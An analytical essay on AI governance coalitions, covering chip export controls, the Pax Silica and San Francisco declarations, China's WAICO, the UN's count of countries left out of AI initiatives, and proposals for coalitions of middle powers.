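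The strongest argument against the controls is that they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those sales pay for research that could eventually end the choke point. Nobody can yet show whether the years gained outweigh that risk.

Denying a country chips can also provoke retaliation. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced export controls that would have covered foreign goods with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, much like the American rules on foreign products. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended an extension of its own export blacklist.

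### Pax Silica

Six weeks after that truce, on 12 December 2025, the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed the *Pax Silica Declaration*. They hoped to reduce "excessive dependencies" throughout the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State who leads the initiative, said in January 2026 that China's export controls had made companies look properly at their own suppliers (Hudson Institute, *Pax Silica*, 2026, event transcript).

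The group grew quickly, and counts of its members differ slightly:

- **December 2025:** seven signatories.
- **January 2026:** nine, after Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined.
- **June 2026:** 24 countries, the figure Helberg gave in IANS's *AI security* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Union had joined that week, as Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan after the June summit.
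- **August 2026:** 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*.

The counts of 24, 25 and 26 probably differ because the sources treat the European Union and Taiwan differently. Another 2026 document, on wider access to AI, has 35 signatories.

A supply coalition can grow like this because it does not need every supplier. Seven countries that develop new mines and factories still benefit if an eighth stays out, though the eighth may bring a useful mineral or port if it joins. Helberg said in January that the members had roughly 76 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity, which seems too high for the nine signatories at the time. The American chip industry estimated that China had about 24 percent of capacity in 2022, so 76 percent would be the rest of the world combined. That would include Taiwan, which had nearly a fifth of capacity and was taking part in Pax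 Silica but had not signed.

An outsider can undermine a supply coalition by selling to its members. If a member pays for a new refinery and a Chinese competitor then cuts its prices, manufacturers in the coalition save money by buying from China, and the refinery closes. Helberg described the problem similarly, and mentioned limits on dependence that members could lower over time, measures against dumping, and preferential access to one another's markets. All three would require members to pay more than they would elsewhere, which is the hard part of the bargain.

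In Pax Silica's founding declaration, the signatories "understand the importance of" addressing unfair market practices and intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate", but they promise no purchases and set no limit on dependence. They also mention cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies, which gives Pax Silica a small element of technology denial. Because each government keeps its own policy, the Netherlands could sign in the same week that it was lobbying against the ASML bill.

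### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed a more specific document in San Francisco, at what the State Department called a founders' retreat. Britain and Japan had endorsed the Paris Declaration on AI safety days earlier, but the United States did not sign it.

The ten agreed on two categories of assets to protect (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, energy and communications networks, and the digital platforms that manage them. In January, Helberg had asked for shared definitions of both, saying that the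 United States did not want to integrate its supply chains with a country and then discover that a foreign military owned that country's biggest port.

The signatories also proposed five working groups:

1. Policies that favour innovation.
2. Adoption of AI in important industries.
3. Cooperation along the supply chain.
4. Safe harbours and hubs for supply chain security.
5. Security and resilience.

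The signatories called for stronger enforcement of national rules but created no immediate trade restrictions or treaty-like duties, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. The governments themselves would have to decide on any restrictions later.

Thirty-five governments signed the statement on access to AI, about 25 signed the founding declaration, and ten signed the document that contains definitions. Ten signatories make 45 pairs of negotiators, compared with 300 pairs for 25 signatories. This pattern may suggest, but does not prove, that a coalition that grows must form a smaller one before it can act.

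The evidence is thin, though. Maxwell, citing Bloomberg, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days, so the ten may just have been the first to sign. So far they have agreed on what deserves protection and proposed places to discuss it, which the larger group could also have done. The theory would have better support if, for example, the ten adopted a limit on Chinese minerals after the 25 had failed to.

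The ten countries are also an odd choice for a group meant to act. The group did not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, which hold the tightest choke points in chipmaking, but did include several countries with little chip production. Less than two years before, the diffusion rule had placed five of the ten (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) in its middle tier. Building a chip factory takes years, so companies that invest in a partner country because of its trusted status risk another change in US policy.

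A large coalition can also act without a permanent inner circle. In January, Helberg planned working groups that would draw on each country's strengths, so one group of members could work on minerals and another on ports. This is closer to Naím's approach.

### Non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States

Bean lists these criticisms of Pax Silica and adds that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed group of its kind for preserving American technological leadership, though that is less reassuring to anyone who doesn't share that goal.

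Helberg responds to the complaint that nothing is binding by arguing that flexibility lets members shape the group's priorities and get on with projects. This is reasonable for a port or a training programme, because two or three willing governments can go ahead without the rest. It is a poor answer to the problem of cheap Chinese supplies, because each member is better off buying them while the others pay more for alternatives.

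The lack of focus has a similar defence. An AI data centre needs chips, electricity, minerals and cables, and a shortage of any of them can delay it. But a list of everything that matters does little to help decide what to pay for first, and funding is modest so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A single advanced chip factory costs well over $10 billion, so the fund would matter mainly if it attracted private and foreign state investors, as the department hopes.

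Bean accepts that the United States is at the centre and sees an advantage in it. The shared declaration is the hub, and Washington negotiates separately with each partner according to what that partner can offer. With 25 signatories, that means 24 relationships instead of the 300 needed if every pair negotiated, which makes a large group much easier to run. But the partners seldom negotiate with one another, so they can't easily resist American priorities together. Bean warns that the approach will fail if partners don't see clear benefits.

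In the Philippines, many people already doubt the benefits. The government has agreed to host an industrial hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, and more than 70 organizations have formed a network to oppose it. Maxwell reports government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Opponents also fear it would displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

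A planned project in Panama would do the most to connect securing supply chains with restricting access to chips. The State Department wants to use AI and cryptographic records to verify cargo there. Trusted shipments would move faster, and Bean thinks the tracking data could also help governments enforce controls on AI chips. The department offered up to $50 million and closed applications on 20 August 2026, but as of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the award or started work.

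## The objection that small coalitions exclude most of the world

The objection that small coalitions exclude most of the world combines three arguments. The first is that people should have a say in AI rules that affect them, and most countries have none. The second is that a coalition can't limit frontier models if a country able to build them stays outside. The third is that excluded countries may form rival groups, dividing the world. Only the first, about legitimacy, is a reason to include most countries. A hundred more members would do little to restrain a developer in California or Beijing, and a single powerful outsider can start a rival group even if most countries join.

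### What the count of 118 countries measures

Critics often cite a figure from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body's experts picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many each country had endorsed. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had endorsed none and seven had endorsed all. The sample consisted of:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019)
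- a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly rich democracies founded in 2020
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024)
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023) and the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | All countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
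| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

The figure of seven is less striking than it looks because the sample included the G7's own statement, so only G7 members could have endorsed every item. Removing that statement would not change the figure of 118, since every G7 country also endorsed the other six items. But the 118 does depend on the decision to leave out the UN's own work. Nearly every country took part in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and in two General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, so counting any of these would have cut the 118 almost to zero.

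Some of the 118 countries are active in AI. Nine were among the top 60 AI nations, according to a draft presentation from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* still used the figure in September 2025, and there seems to be no newer count. The number is probably lower now. For example, Ethiopia and Cameroon have since joined a Chinese-led AI organization, and Sierra Leone has endorsed the Paris Declaration.

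### Membership without a say

The argument from legitimacy also requires that a coalition's decisions affect outsiders, and some decisions affect them more than others. Export controls on chips affect outsiders most, since their purpose is to deny outsiders chips. A joint British and American test of a new model takes nothing from anyone else, and may make the model safer for users everywhere. Deciding how much risk is acceptable before a release falls in between, because it doesn't target outsiders but a dangerous model could harm them too.

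A seat must also bring some influence. Governments don't always represent their people, and one country among 193 may have little say. Nearly 170 countries could speak at the UN's Dialogue in July 2026, but they had no rule to vote on.

Defenders of small coalitions usually reply that other countries can join later. Naím, who conceded that his approach would look undemocratic, expected latecomers to accept the founders' rules. The Friends of the Hiroshima process accepted the G7's code in this way.

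Countries that join an agreement late do sometimes change its terms. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to comply. They had this leverage because their factories might have made enough of the chemicals to undo the agreement, but Togo has no similar leverage over an agreement on frontier AI.

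Most of the 118 would therefore need rights written into the agreement, such as a review after a few years in which all members vote on equal terms. Without such rights, countries that join later through open accession can accept the rules but have no say in them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes similar rights for a coalition of middle powers, with supermajority votes on how to share out major resources. But it also ties each member's access to shared technology to its contribution, which would leave poor countries with less.

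### Which absences matter

The UN advisory body argued that AI rules must "span the globe to be effective", partly so that countries don't compete by lowering their standards. A limit on frontier models would need fewer countries, at present mainly the United States and China. But no safety coalition with a continuing programme has included both.

China attended the 2024 Seoul summit, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the voluntary safety commitments. But China was not among the countries that agreed there to build a network of safety institutes, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* recounts.

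The gap matters more as Chinese models improve. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (August 2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked behind only two of Anthropic's models on the Vals Index, which compares model performance. Its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. A limit agreed among the network's members would not have applied to Kimi K3's training, and nobody can now recall the released copies.

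Neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration, so a limit based on either text would be weaker still.

Inviting the American and Chinese governments might not help. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that Washington has no incentive to restrain its companies through international agreements when it can regulate them at home, and that Beijing cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights and training. If this is right, both governments would refuse these terms in a universal forum too. The argument from effectiveness would then count against the UN as much as against a small coalition.

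However, many useful tasks don't require every developer to take part. A developer outside the coalition can defeat a limit on training by exceeding it, but a shared test method still works for the countries that use it. Institutes in other countries can even test Kimi K3 without asking China, because its weights are public. They would need Chinese cooperation to test a Chinese model before its release, when testing could prevent the most harm.

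### Does exclusion create rivals?

In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published ten days after the declaration, two writers for the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle". They argued that shutting out China would raise costs and leave the signatories' own companies with fewer customers, and that a few countries can't define AI governance for all humanity. The article was commentary, not a government statement.

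Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

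China would probably have started some organization like WAICO even if small coalitions had not excluded it. It proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed. The American chip controls of 2022 or the network of safety institutes may have contributed to its decision, but China had already published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had invited it. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite 2021 research that found China had long wanted to make the rules for AI.

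Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, instead attributes the rival groups to governments' dependence on a few companies that control chips, computing power and models. Nvidia, for instance, supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres. Governments respond by forming "techno-blocs", selective alliances with one another and with these companies, to control important technology and keep others out. In one such arrangement, the United States gave the Emirates access to Nvidia's chips, and the Emirates accepted American security standards and offered money and cheap energy.

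On this theory, blocs would form even if nobody had excluded China. Weymouth supports the theory with examples but doesn't test it against other explanations. It fits the chip coalitions, but it fits WAICO less well because WAICO doesn't yet control any chips or computing power. Weymouth also expects blocs to create a hierarchy in which a few states and companies control the frontier and everyone else has less sovereignty. That would make the legitimacy problem worse even for countries that join.

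### Is WAICO universal?

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that "all parties" were welcome to join WAICO (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations*, 2026).

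Far fewer countries signed up to China's new AI governance body than were invited. The 37 signatories are about a fifth of the world's countries and include no G7 member. India also stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

Guey and colleagues compared WAICO with 14 other AI initiatives, using public documents. They recorded each one's entry rule and placed its membership on a scale from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also scored how strongly each initiative emphasizes certain principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1. To find an initiative's orientation, they added its scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. A last score, from 0 to 5, gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are six of the 15:

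| Initiative | Entry rule | Breadth | Orientation | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Open to all | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | Open to all | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| Network of safety institutes | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |

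The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, conclude that no established global body combines open membership, no test of values and a focus on development. By the researchers' scores, Western-led groups pay little attention to development, which helps explain why WAICO appeals to poorer countries.

WAICO gets the maximum score for breadth because the researchers scored its proposed design, a month before any country had signed. The study is therefore better evidence of WAICO's plans than of what it has become. The breadth scores also aren't shares of the world's countries, since a network of ten members gets 0.25. The researchers haven't checked whether other people would give the same scores, and they chose their 15 cases from more than 100.

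They made three predictions, which the first signings can begin to test. They expected most members to be developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, and that has happened. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, and so far it is small, though Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. Finally, they predicted that WAICO would set no political condition for entry. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions none in its summary of the agreement. But a country that joins without political conditions can still have little influence, and WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

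WAICO therefore invites all states to join, but not all have. Its members can also join other groups, so it isn't yet a closed bloc. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, then signed the Call for Control. Weymouth expects countries to belong to several blocs at once.

The US State Department may want to stop countries from joining some other initiatives alongside Pax Silica. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the department to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on access to AI. According to Brookings, the draft says they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

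The letter doesn't name China, so it could also apply to a group of American allies that wanted more independence. Wilkinson and colleagues call Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities" because it is based more on what members can supply than on shared values. A demand for exclusivity would make Pax Silica more like an alliance and force countries such as Kazakhstan to choose a side.

### Coalition fatigue and the middle powers

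Belonging to many groups has its own drawbacks. Abhinandan Kumar, writing for the Lowy Institute, describes a "coalition fatigue" in which governments attend more meetings and issue more joint statements without achieving much more. Kumar is writing about small coalitions in general, but AI diplomacy in 2026 fits the description. The UN's Dialogue and the WAICO signing were ten days apart, and the Paris and San Francisco declarations came within a week of each other. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each meeting, but a small one may have to choose which to attend, so it can have less influence even when more groups are open to it.

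Enlarging the existing groups has drawbacks too. Kumar's example is the BRICS group of emerging economies, which has taken in new members. Its foreign ministers met in New Delhi in 2026 and failed to agree on a joint statement, mainly because Iran and the United Arab Emirates disagreed about the conflict in West Asia.

Some middle powers nevertheless want more coalitions. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that countries like his negotiate from weakness when they face a great power alone. He proposed different coalitions for different issues, including cooperation on AI among like-minded democracies.

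Brookings makes a more detailed case, with a recent example of the danger. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Brookings proposes a coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea that would concentrate on AI for robots, factories and critical infrastructure. Members would promise to buy a set share of certain products from one another's companies, giving those companies dependable customers. Public authorities in the European Union already spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, works and services, while the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" are to receive up to 10 billion euros of public money. Redirecting part of existing purchasing budgets is probably easier than raising new money.

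The plan would still leave its members dependent on the United States for chips. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings wants to build on, would use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Brookings estimates that the plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions.

A coalition of middle powers like this one could give its members more bargaining power, even without American or Chinese participation. But it offers little to most of the 118 countries, which have neither advanced factories nor large public budgets, and it would be another group that makes decisions without them.

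### Linking small groups to the UN

Another approach is to let small groups do the work and give every country a chance to examine it. Kumar expects great powers to deal with each other directly, small groups to coordinate particular tasks, and universal bodies to supply legitimacy and broad norms.

The UN advisory body recommended an exchange that would keep a register of AI standards, debate how organizations write them and identify gaps. It also recommended a UN policy dialogue where governments could report serious AI incidents. The network of safety institutes could, for example, submit a test method to the exchange, and a country outside the network could point out that the method doesn't work in its languages before other governments adopt it.

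This would give outsiders a voice earlier than open accession does, though the small group could still ignore them. It would not address the American and Chinese refusals. The Call for Control suggests a new UN institution, but that would need those two governments' consent as well.

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that rapid progress is possible until a crisis makes it too damaging to do nothing. They point out that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. They don't think a crisis is enough by itself, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies and open private channels between rivals. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents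 six months after the paper appeared, so at least some preparation is already possible.

Even a crisis that produced broad coordination might not give most countries a say. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two conventions within five months through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had more than 100 members. After the financial crisis, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, whose members come from only about two dozen countries. An emergency leaves little time to build a new institution, so the countries that shaped AI rules after a crisis would probably be those already in whichever body was ready to act.
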